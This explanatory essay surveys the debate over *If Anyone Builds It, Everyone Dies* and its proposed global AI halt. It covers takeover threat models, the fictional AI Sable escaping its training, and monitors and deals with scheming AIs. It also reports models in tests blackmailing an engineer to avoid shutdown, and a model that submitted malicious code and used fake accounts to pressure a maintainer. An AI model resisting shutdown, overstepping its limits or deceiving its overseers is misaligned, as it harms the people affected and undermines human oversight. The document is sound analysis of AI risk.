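# Will MacAskill, Clara Collier and other critics of the global halt proposed in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

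## The book's case for a halt and the critics who answered it

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a general-audience book about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that governments must therefore stop its development worldwide. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, and Soares is its president.

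Many of the book's critics already thought AI was dangerous. Some belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and others are close to it. They take seriously the prospect of AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower humanity against its will, whether or not everyone dies. They reject the book's near-certainty of extinction, and several also reject the halt.

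The book's argument predates the AI systems it now concerns. In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book, Clara Collier recounts that Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, came to fear the project, and had set out most of the present case in blog posts by 2008. She counts it against the book that its conclusions have stayed the same even though the technology has changed completely.

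### The premises

Without its parables, the book's case has six steps. The journalist Jakub Kraus explains most of them in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The forecaster Peter Wildeford drew up a similar list, which Max Harms of MIRI reprints in *Contra Collier on IABIED*.

1. Superintelligence is possible, and someone will eventually build it. No law of physics keeps silicon below the level of brains, several companies are openly trying, and AI that does AI research could shorten the road.
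2. Developers grow AIs; they do not design them. An automatic procedure adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Engineers can inspect every weight without learning what behaviour the weights add up to, much as parents could read a child's DNA and not know the child.
3. Training does not reliably instil the intended goals. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and went on to invent sucralose and contraception. An AI would likewise pick up drives that went along with good scores in training and lead somewhere else in new conditions.
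4. Most goals make power useful. Whatever an AI wants, it will probably get more of it by staying switched on, gathering resources and removing threats. Humans use resources and can switch machines off, so the AI needs no malice to want them out of the way.
5. The first real test cannot be repeated. Developers can experiment on AIs too weak to take over, but those experiments happen under different conditions from the ones that matter. When an AI strong enough to take over turns out to have the wrong goals, nobody gets to correct the mistake.
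6. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

The last step also depends on the claim that humanity would lose the fight. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army, because a superintelligence would think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find technologies nobody had foreseen.

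The third premise describes a failure of alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what its developers or humanity intend. The LessWrong essay *IABIED Book Review* supplies a small laboratory example that the book lacks. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to reach a coin in a video game, always putting the coin at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned identical scores in training, so training could not favour one over the other. The experiment shows how training can produce an unintended goal, though this goal is far from wanting to get rid of people.

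The same essay identifies the difficulty of alignment as the point on which most informed readers disagree, and notes that the case for stopping depends on it. Collier thinks the fifth step also depends on an unstated premise, that there will be a discontinuity, a sudden jump in ability that makes experience with earlier systems a poor guide. MIRI's older writing derived such a jump from an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that results when AI systems do AI research. Harms denies that the book relies on either.

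### The halt

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a global halt, an enforced worldwide stop to the development of more capable general AI. The proposal's most notorious detail is that it would make it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Nine of those chips, NVIDIA's H100s, cost at least $270,000, and companies train their leading models on tens of thousands. In their online supplement, under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they admit that something would be lost. They defend the low number by arguing that a limit set too low hampers a few hobbyists and researchers, while one set too high kills everyone.

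They also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. Two months after the book came out, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), governance researchers at MIRI, published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They presented it in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The website draft sets up an agency under a fifteen-member council that mostly decides by majority. The later agreement instead gives control to the United States and China, acting unanimously, and invites all other countries to join.

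The agreement measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and must accept monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that both American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, and so is further training of an existing model beyond 10²³.

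These limits are low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the permitted maximum, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times. People could keep using the models they already have, and developers could seek permission for narrow systems, such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

To make the ceilings enforceable, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and bring every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored buildings. That threshold is twice the book's figure but "likely still safe for some time yet", according to a note to the website draft. At their full rated speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not get far quickly. Governments could monitor new chips where they are made, because production depends on a few companies. NVIDIA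 designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of one of the key machines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a rival supply chain would probably take more than a decade to build.

Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that went on for four years, the sixteen chips could produce in nine days a model that would once have taken them two years. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to police those. The most uncomfortable part of their plan is therefore a ban on research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would also cover work on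 more efficient AI chips and on training across scattered machines. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

If a country or company carried on regardless, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. The last resort is a cyber or military attack on the facility. Under MIRI's conditions, attackers must try the alternatives first except in an emergency, limit the harm to others, state their reasons publicly and stop once the dangerous work stops. The executive council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Critics who speak of bombing data centres are therefore describing something in the proposal, though it is the most extreme measure.

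The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might lower the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and they want an agreement that could hold if it proves very hard. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might wait until alignment researchers have a record of solved problems spanning several years, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project takes over development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. They concede that the political will for a global agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and moving to stronger ones later.

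### The critics

Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, posted a short review on X in September 2025 that drew over a hundred thousand views. He said he was disappointed with the book's arguments, but described the risk of misaligned takeover as "enormously important". Much of his disagreement rests on the difference between imperfect and catastrophic misalignment. An AI is imperfectly misaligned if it does not always try to do what its developer or user intended, and catastrophically misaligned if it tries hard to disempower humanity whenever it has the chance. He thinks evidence of imperfect misalignment in today's systems falls well short of showing that future ones will be catastrophically misaligned.

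Collier edits *Asterisk*, a magazine with many readers in effective altruism, and published her review there the same month. She calls herself a rationalist, a member of the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well, and says she seriously worries about superintelligent AI. She mainly criticizes the quality of the argument. She finds the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts and refers curious readers to those posts.

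Other responses appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, the rationalists' main discussion site. Posting on either is a poor guide to a writer's allegiance, since MIRI's staff publish their replies there too. Harms answered a review by Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who identifies with effective altruism, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered MacAskill in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many more opinions in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some were mixed. Wildeford found the book's claims overconfident but still called it "a much-needed missing piece". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought the first two parts were the best popular explanation of the risk, but would tell people to skip the third, which contains the policy proposal.

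### Three questions

MacAskill attacked the book's argument and dismissed its policy, and Bensinger wrongly concluded that he was more or less asking governments to sit back and let companies race. "I really don't think that!" MacAskill answered. He wanted society to have the option of slowing AI down, and called the present situation crazy. Bensinger had already conceded, in an exchange with Shlegeris, that he had been overconfident, but maintained that most readers of MacAskill's short review would have taken it as he did. A reader who sees only that someone rejects the argument and the policy will naturally guess that he thinks the danger is small. That guess is unsafe, because whether the argument holds, whether the policy is right and how great the danger is are separate questions.

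Collier writes mostly about whether the book proves that doom is nearly certain. A gap in the proof is a reason not to be certain, but it leaves open whether the danger is one in a hundred or one in two. Shlegeris told Bensinger that weaker claims, such as that AI companies are reckless and governments should get involved, matter more for decisions. But he thought reviewers were entitled to answer the strong claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to make it central.

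MacAskill puts the risk between 1% and 10% and regards anything from 1% to 40% as compatible with his general outlook. A blogger called Nostream, whom Mowshowitz discusses, says 10–20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. These figures are hard to compare because some concern takeover and others extinction or a broader catastrophe. The book's claim is also conditional on somebody building superintelligence with current methods, whereas a forecast has to allow for the chance that nobody does. Differences in definition can explain some of the spread, but hardly the gap between MacAskill and Yudkowsky.

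Judging whether a global halt is the right response requires a view about what else might work, as well as an estimate of the risk. MacAskill favours "everything and the kitchen sink", a portfolio of many technical and political measures pursued at once, each of which lowers the risk somewhat. Yudkowsky and Soares think such measures come nowhere near solving the problem. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt, so their case does not depend on the book's near-certainty. Mowshowitz does not endorse the book's full demand, but he writes that if he held Nostream's 10–20% estimate, he would want nobody to build superintelligence for a while, provided there was a way to arrange it.

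## Whether AIs trained with current methods would try to take over

The book's claim covers any superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*. A critic can dispute this without defending today's training, by arguing that methods of this general kind have a fair chance of producing an AI that leaves people in charge. MacAskill thinks they do. He argues that developers have far more control over an AI's goals than evolution had over human ones, and that an AI with somewhat wrong goals may still not want to seize power.

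### The evolution analogy

Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they invented sucralose and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that the link between what developers train an AI for and what it ends up caring about will be complicated, and perhaps impossible to predict.

MacAskill agrees that training does not automatically carry over to new conditions, and he thinks the analogy with evolution explains this well to a layperson. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Evolution has no foresight, so it did not select for creatures that would keep maximizing their offspring once contraception existed, whereas developers do aim for good behaviour in new situations. Developers can watch an AI in a huge range of environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape a single mind in detail, while evolution could only select among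 random genomes. They can use interpretability tools to see some of what goes on inside a model. They can also train against a desire for power or replication, which evolution strongly favoured.

Jeremy Gillen replied on LessWrong that MacAskill had attacked one premise as if it were the whole argument. He reconstructs the book's chapter like this:

1. The relation between training and the preferences it produces is complicated, and nobody understands it well. The evolution analogy, along with several examples from AI, supports only this step.
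2. Some of the resulting faults are hard to spot, and some are hard to fix.
3. Some appear only after an AI has learned and deliberated a great deal, or has reflected on itself and changed, or has built new AIs.
4. So nobody can realistically remove all the faults with anything like present understanding.

On this reading, the analogy alone shows only that fools should not attempt alignment. MacAskill's list of tools is relevant to how well developers can spot and fix faults, but Gillen complains that it doesn't address faults that appear late. The strong conclusion doesn't follow without those faults. Gillen also notes that the book's chapter gives a few examples of faults that are hard to spot, but doesn't support the claim that some are hard to fix.

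Shlegeris found the reconstruction helpful and the complaint unfair. Gillen had said that the analogy concerns a single training run, while MacAskill's points concern the whole process of developing an AI. Shlegeris answered that the book never makes this distinction carefully and that very few readers would. If the argument is about one run, he said, Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain what changes when developers examine the results and adjust. Neither he nor Gillen could remember them doing so. Gillen thought readers could work it out once they accepted that strange goals are hard to detect and that fixes often fail in new conditions. But MacAskill disputes those claims, so undecided readers need evidence for them.

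Bensinger offers a version of the argument that leaves out evolution. In his version, training for success produces a mind with many separate drives whose combined effect is good performance in training. He thinks today's models already look like this, and that the companies' repairs hide faults without fixing their causes. He says researchers work hard to keep a model within bounds, but it breaks them when a user switches to Portuguese. If most repairs are like that, MacAskill's tools are much less useful than they seem.

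### What the tools achieve

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model can blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material brought it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a human faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text.

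That result favours MacAskill. Developers taught the model reasons for behaving well in one kind of situation, and it also behaved well in a different kind, as they had intended. The same experiments also support Bensinger's worry about shallow fixes. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5.

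Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligence is still an unsolved problem, and that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose catastrophic action. The models in their experiments were also too weak to take over. The experiments therefore provide considerable evidence about whether developers can fix faults they have noticed, but very little about faults that emerge after an AI has rethought its goals or built a successor.

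Other work from Anthropic's research programme has the same limit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and Gillen worries about faults that nobody knows to measure.

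In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how the models should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had seen earlier. This helps the critics' case, because it shows that developers can influence how training generalizes, which evolution could not do. It also helps the book's case, because the same alignment training can produce different values, and developers can't tell from good behaviour during that training which values a model has learned.

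Looking inside a model might reveal its goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now uses monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Developers need them more than they used to because models' written reasoning is becoming less revealing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which is more pessimistic than the advice experiment alone would suggest. MacAskill called the view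 from interpretability limited and partial, and that is still accurate. Nobody has shown that interpretability would reveal the goals of an AI much more capable than its developers.

### From imperfect to catastrophic misalignment

MacAskill also argues that even if some faults remain after all this, the resulting misalignment need not be catastrophic, because an AI with a faulty goal would not necessarily seek power.

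An incident from July 2026 is a hard case for this distinction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that in later replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, though when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

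This is imperfect misalignment by MacAskill's definitions, since nothing in the incident was a bid for control over humanity. It still weakens the hope that a model that can recognize harm will avoid causing it. A takeover would probably also involve deceiving and pressuring people, on a far larger scale. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also more often described the situation as a test, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes the stakes are real.

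Mowshowitz rejects the distinction for superintelligence. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he calls MacAskill's argument "at best deeply confused", because the book's whole thesis is that imperfect alignment becomes catastrophic in a superhuman AI. Bensinger explains that this might happen because an AI finds options, as it grows more capable, that its developers never considered, let alone trained for. In a comment that Bensinger reproduces, Yudkowsky says the likely problem is an AI whose goals look roughly right in training but are best satisfied outside training by something very different from what people hoped. A superintelligence could do far more to pursue such goals than a chatbot can.

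This is a good reason not to infer safety from how mild today's failures are, and people who are pleased with today's models accept it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he remained very worried about future ones. However, the argument describes how a small fault could become fatal without showing that nearly every small fault would, and the book's confident conclusion depends on that second claim.

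### Deals with risk-averse AIs

MacAskill also argues that an AI with thoroughly wrong goals might not rebel. In his review, according to Bensinger, he imagined a superintelligence that cared about paperclips but was risk-averse and kept its promises, and suggested that humanity might be perfectly safe with it. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there have a lot to lose, and that developers could put AIs in a similar position by paying them.

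How much an AI would have to be paid to stay loyal depends on its attitude to risk. MacAskill gave Wiblin the example of an AI that values every dollar equally and has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. That AI would have to be paid at least $500 trillion. In June he and the philosopher Elliott Thornley published the full proposal, *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). The paper proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, so that they prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

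Their main example is an AI that values *w* dollars of wealth at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). This value rises quickly and then flattens out just below 1, so a few hundred dollars is worth almost as much to the AI as the universe. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning a rebellion, gets nothing if it loses, and sees only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Rebelling then has an expected value of 0.50. Cooperating for *x* dollars has an expected value of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), which overtakes 0.50 when *x* is about $394.

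Bensinger had already raised two objections to the idea. Risk aversion restrains an AI only while seizing power is the riskier choice, and leaving humans in charge is also risky because they might, for instance, build a bolder AI. He also thinks AIs are very unlikely to value promises for their own sake, so an AI that made a bargain while weak would stop keeping it once it was confident of winning.

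The arithmetic supports him about strong AIs. No payment can score more than 1, so an AI that is 90% sure of being paid and 95% sure of winning will rebel whatever it is offered. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that deals fail with AIs that are nearly certain to win, but disputes the point about the dangers of leaving humans in charge. MacAskill and Thornley argue that a risk-averse AI cares almost as much about making a catastrophe less severe as about preventing it, and that wages let it secure a little of what it wants in advance. That answer works only if the AI expects to receive and spend its pay even in cases where the catastrophe happens.

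So the proposal concerns the AIs that come before superintelligence, as MacAskill told Wiblin, and gives no reason to expect a misaligned superintelligence to leave people in charge. *Making deals with early schemers* also focuses on misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over themselves. Developers could pay such AIs to do safety research or to inform on other AIs. MacAskill suggested offering a million dollars to any AI that could demonstrate its own misalignment. The safety researcher Alex Mallen objected that risk aversion might only delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed. Thornley agreed that takeover could eventually become the most reliable option, but thought people could pay for a great deal of evidence and useful work before then.

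An AI would also have to believe the offer. It cannot sue a company that breaks its word, and the company controls nearly everything the AI sees, so a generous offer may look like another test. MacAskill suggests independent institutions to guarantee payment, and phrases that companies promise never to use deceptively.

A more basic difficulty is that, as in the evolution analogy, training would differ from the situation that matters. Developers can train an AI on gambles over small sums, but they cannot safely give it a real chance to take over the world and correct it if it accepts. They would have to hope that caution learned on small gambles carries over to that one. MacAskill and Thornley think instilling caution is still easier than instilling good values, because developers can calculate the right answer to every gamble and because the AI may want anything, even paperclips, as long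 as it is cautious about resources. But an AI already hiding large ambitions could fake caution throughout training. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites early experiments on language models in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones, though those high stakes were hypothetical.

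## Whether gradual progress gives humanity more than one chance

Developers can practise only on AIs too weak to take over, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test." Collier and MacAskill reply that if AI improves gradually, this practice may be good enough.

### What the one-shot argument assumes

Collier looks for what the conclusion takes for granted. Her argument has four steps:

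1. Yudkowsky and Soares say alignment will fail because people hardly ever solve a difficult technical problem without learning from their mistakes, and here the first mistake is fatal.
2. Developers already make mistakes with weaker AIs and learn from them. So the argument works only if those AIs teach too little about the dangerous one.
3. They would teach too little only if the dangerous AI were radically different from them, which requires a discontinuity.
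4. The book barely defends one. Collier counts two sentences on the subject in the introduction, and points out that AI has so far improved quickly but fairly predictably.

She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years between those levels.

Collier also finds it suspicious that Yudkowsky's conclusion has not changed since 2008. At that time, he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and as she remembers it, he expected the AI's values to warp as it rapidly improved itself. He and Soares now argue that an AI's values will go wrong because developers grow AIs and cannot write values into them. Collier asks why the book spends so long on the design of today's models if superintelligence is dangerous whatever its design.

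Max Harms answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that those chapters give readers something familiar to think about and show how little researchers understand. He also remembers the old argument differently. In his account, nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would find them, and he thinks nobody knows now. If he is right, the conclusion has lasted because the same obstacle remains. But then the details of current training only illustrate the problem, and they give little reason for a reader who doubts the general argument to accept it.

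MacAskill makes a similar point to Collier's. He says Yudkowsky and Soares skip the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In his scenario, people first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align or control a human-level one, then use both on the next, so nobody has to align a strong superintelligence unaided. They would have vast amounts of AI labour for this, and a much better idea of what the first superintelligences will be like.

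### One shot without a jump

Harms rejects the third step. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt to deflect it, because failure would be global and permanent. He says current alignment work is likewise relevant but insufficient. He agrees that a long, slow period of experience with weaker AIs would help. But he argues that an AI that tried to take over and failed would not give people experience with one that could succeed, and that an AI might not scheme seriously until scheming had become worthwhile.

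Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would work, and the general's conduct before that day is a poor guide to his conduct afterwards. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind, catch him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, and train him out of the habit, he would have to hope that the training held once a coup could succeed.

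I think the example defeats the third step as Collier first put it, since there can be a threshold without a jump.

The ruler may still succeed, and his odds are much better if he has studied the general for years and has other officers to set against him. MacAskill pressed this point in his answer to Bensinger, asking how anyone can be sure that current work, if merely insufficient, will still be insufficient after AIs have contributed to it and people have secured extra time.

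Bensinger expects AI helpers to be as stumped as people are, to sabotage the work, or to be confidently wrong. He thinks an AI clever enough to reach a new understanding of minds is probably clever enough to notice that its own goals differ from ours. Harms doubts that people could make up for this by checking the results. In his reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, he compares them to a bank that has verified 90% of the software written by a contractor it cannot trust, and argues that this does not mean the money is probably safe. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents beat experienced researchers, which shows that helpers need not be stumped, at least when a benchmark can measure the failure they are trying to fix.

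### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

Collier agreed in the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she had been wrong to say the book depends on an intelligence explosion, and her review now refers to "fast takeoff" instead. She still thought the argument needed a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to prove that present plans will certainly fail. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Harms conceded that the book does not prove certainty, and said he would be skeptical of a reader who came away from it as confident as Yudkowsky.

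Her most useful new argument was that there is no fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world, because that also depends on the world's defences. In Bensinger's example, the day on which a coup becomes possible depends on the palace guard as well as the army. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone. She thinks the outcome in that range depends on how people respond, including with help from other AIs. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would take many slow physical experiments.

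Another commenter denied that there would be a decisive test at all. If AIs gradually take over more of the world's work, as genetically enhanced humans might, developers can release imperfect systems and fix the faults they observe. But a gradual transfer of power can also become irreversible, as a third commenter objected, perhaps without warning. Gradual progress gives people more chances to correct mistakes only while they can still act on what they learn.

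### Sable

The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world. Its developer, Galvanic, leaves it thinking for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it finds a way around the training meant to stop it escaping. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares had Sable win without first improving itself very much, to show that their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

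Collier thought the story contained a discontinuity anyway. In her summary, Sable realizes for the first time that it wants new skills, sees that it can get them by changing its own weights, and develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning that people cannot read. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested that every sentence of her summary might be false. Earlier versions of Sable had already thought about avoiding retraining, and the engineers had built the neuralese. The story also relies on three technical advances, not just the one Collier mentioned, and Habryka thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 involved about as many.

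Collier accepted the correction about the engineers. But she pointed out that Sable's thoughts later drift into "something of a different language" that its overseers cannot follow, and that no earlier model in the story deliberately changes itself during training to reason better. Habryka agreed that the ability to do this successfully was new. Bensinger says the overnight run was based on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently done far better than its predecessors on a reasoning test, so a step of that size has a precedent.

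Even a small increase in ability can break a safeguard. One commenter imagined an overseer with no sense of humour, who doesn't notice when a model starts being sarcastic. This supports Harms's argument, because it shows how oversight could fail while ability rises smoothly. But Habryka's corrections don't resolve Collier's main complaint. She asks why lessons from earlier models should be useless against Sable if it only has more of what they had. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "deep capabilities" eventually beat "shallow tricks". Collier objects that this answer relies on its adjectives, and that whether a safeguard holds depends on the AI and the safeguard. The Sable story makes it easier to imagine a takeover without a miraculous jump in ability, but it cannot establish that every safeguard would fail.

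### How long the middle period may last

Shlegeris thinks engineers would scale up a system like Sable in stages, though he doubts this would save a careless company. His larger objection, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), is that the world may be different by the time somebody builds superintelligence. Powerful AI may have been around for years, and researchers may have far more practice with AIs that misbehave in damaging ways. He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that these differences don't matter, and he says they hardly discuss them.

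A commenter on his review compared the opposing hope to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with AI assistance. The commenter considered this only "moderately crazy", but the comparison shows how much the hope depends on the time available.

MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much AI progress as three to five years would at the pace when he wrote. He puts the chance of a much larger speed-up at 10–20%. He told Bensinger that he sees this acceleration as the key challenge, so his optimism does not depend on AI progress staying slow.

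The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a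 factor of 2.3 in either direction.

MacAskill's guess would fit three to five years of progress into one. At one doubling every four months, that progress would amount to nine to fifteen doublings, so fitting it into a year would mean a doubling roughly every three to six weeks. Researchers who needed two months to understand a model would finish after its successor had appeared.

The acceleration has probably begun. METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside and found that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration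 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate still changed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that during 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

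Automating AI research early need not lead to a larger intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. The extra labour may not increase total effort much, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would hold back progress immediately, but the shortage could still do so later. Davidson therefore updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. On that reading, METR's findings imply that MacAskill's crucial period will start sooner, but they don't much change his estimate of how fast it will go.

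AI is also still poor at some parts of AI research. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The test covered only one technique, and its result is compatible with METR's estimate if AI mainly speeds up engineering while people still supply most of the new ideas.

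The unevenness is worrying for alignment. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the work of aligning a superintelligence requires this kind of judgement, because there are no known correct answers to check against. MacAskill's chain requires AI helpers to keep up on both capabilities and safety, but if AI first speeds up the research whose results are easy to check, each generation may do more to make the next one capable than to make it safe.

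### The 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog turns objections like these into a number. He lists five ways humanity might escape, and estimates the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

1. People never build superintelligent agents: 10%.
2. Ordinary training, which rewards behaviour people like, happens to prevent catastrophic misalignment: 70%.
3. Researchers find better alignment methods in time: 70%.
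4. An AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down: 60%.
5. The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

A catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The third and fourth escapes depend heavily on gradual progress. He would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to world-ending with nothing in between, and he expects incidents worse than Chernobyl before a world-ending one. He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring, and compares it to his guess at the risk of dying in a car driven by a ten-year-old.

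Harms objects that multiplying stages can make almost anything look unlikely, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to give each stage a middling probability, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and not update their views enough when they imagine an earlier stage going wrong. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and replied that he had explicitly made each estimate conditional on the earlier failures. Harms argues that he still didn't fully account for those failures. One of his reasons for hope at the third stage is that reinforcement learning can direct an AI's drives, but by then ordinary training, which uses reinforcement learning, has already failed.

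The correction can raise the total considerably. If ordinary training fails, a likely reason is that alignment is harder than he thought, which makes better methods look less promising too. Lowering the third figure from 70% to 30% raises the total to about 6%. If the chance of a timely shutdown also falls to 30%, the total is nearly 11%. Other routes, such as a single rogue AI among many obedient ones, would add to the total. These figures are still far from near-certainty. To reach 95% by this method, someone would have to be about 99% sure that each of the five escapes would fail.

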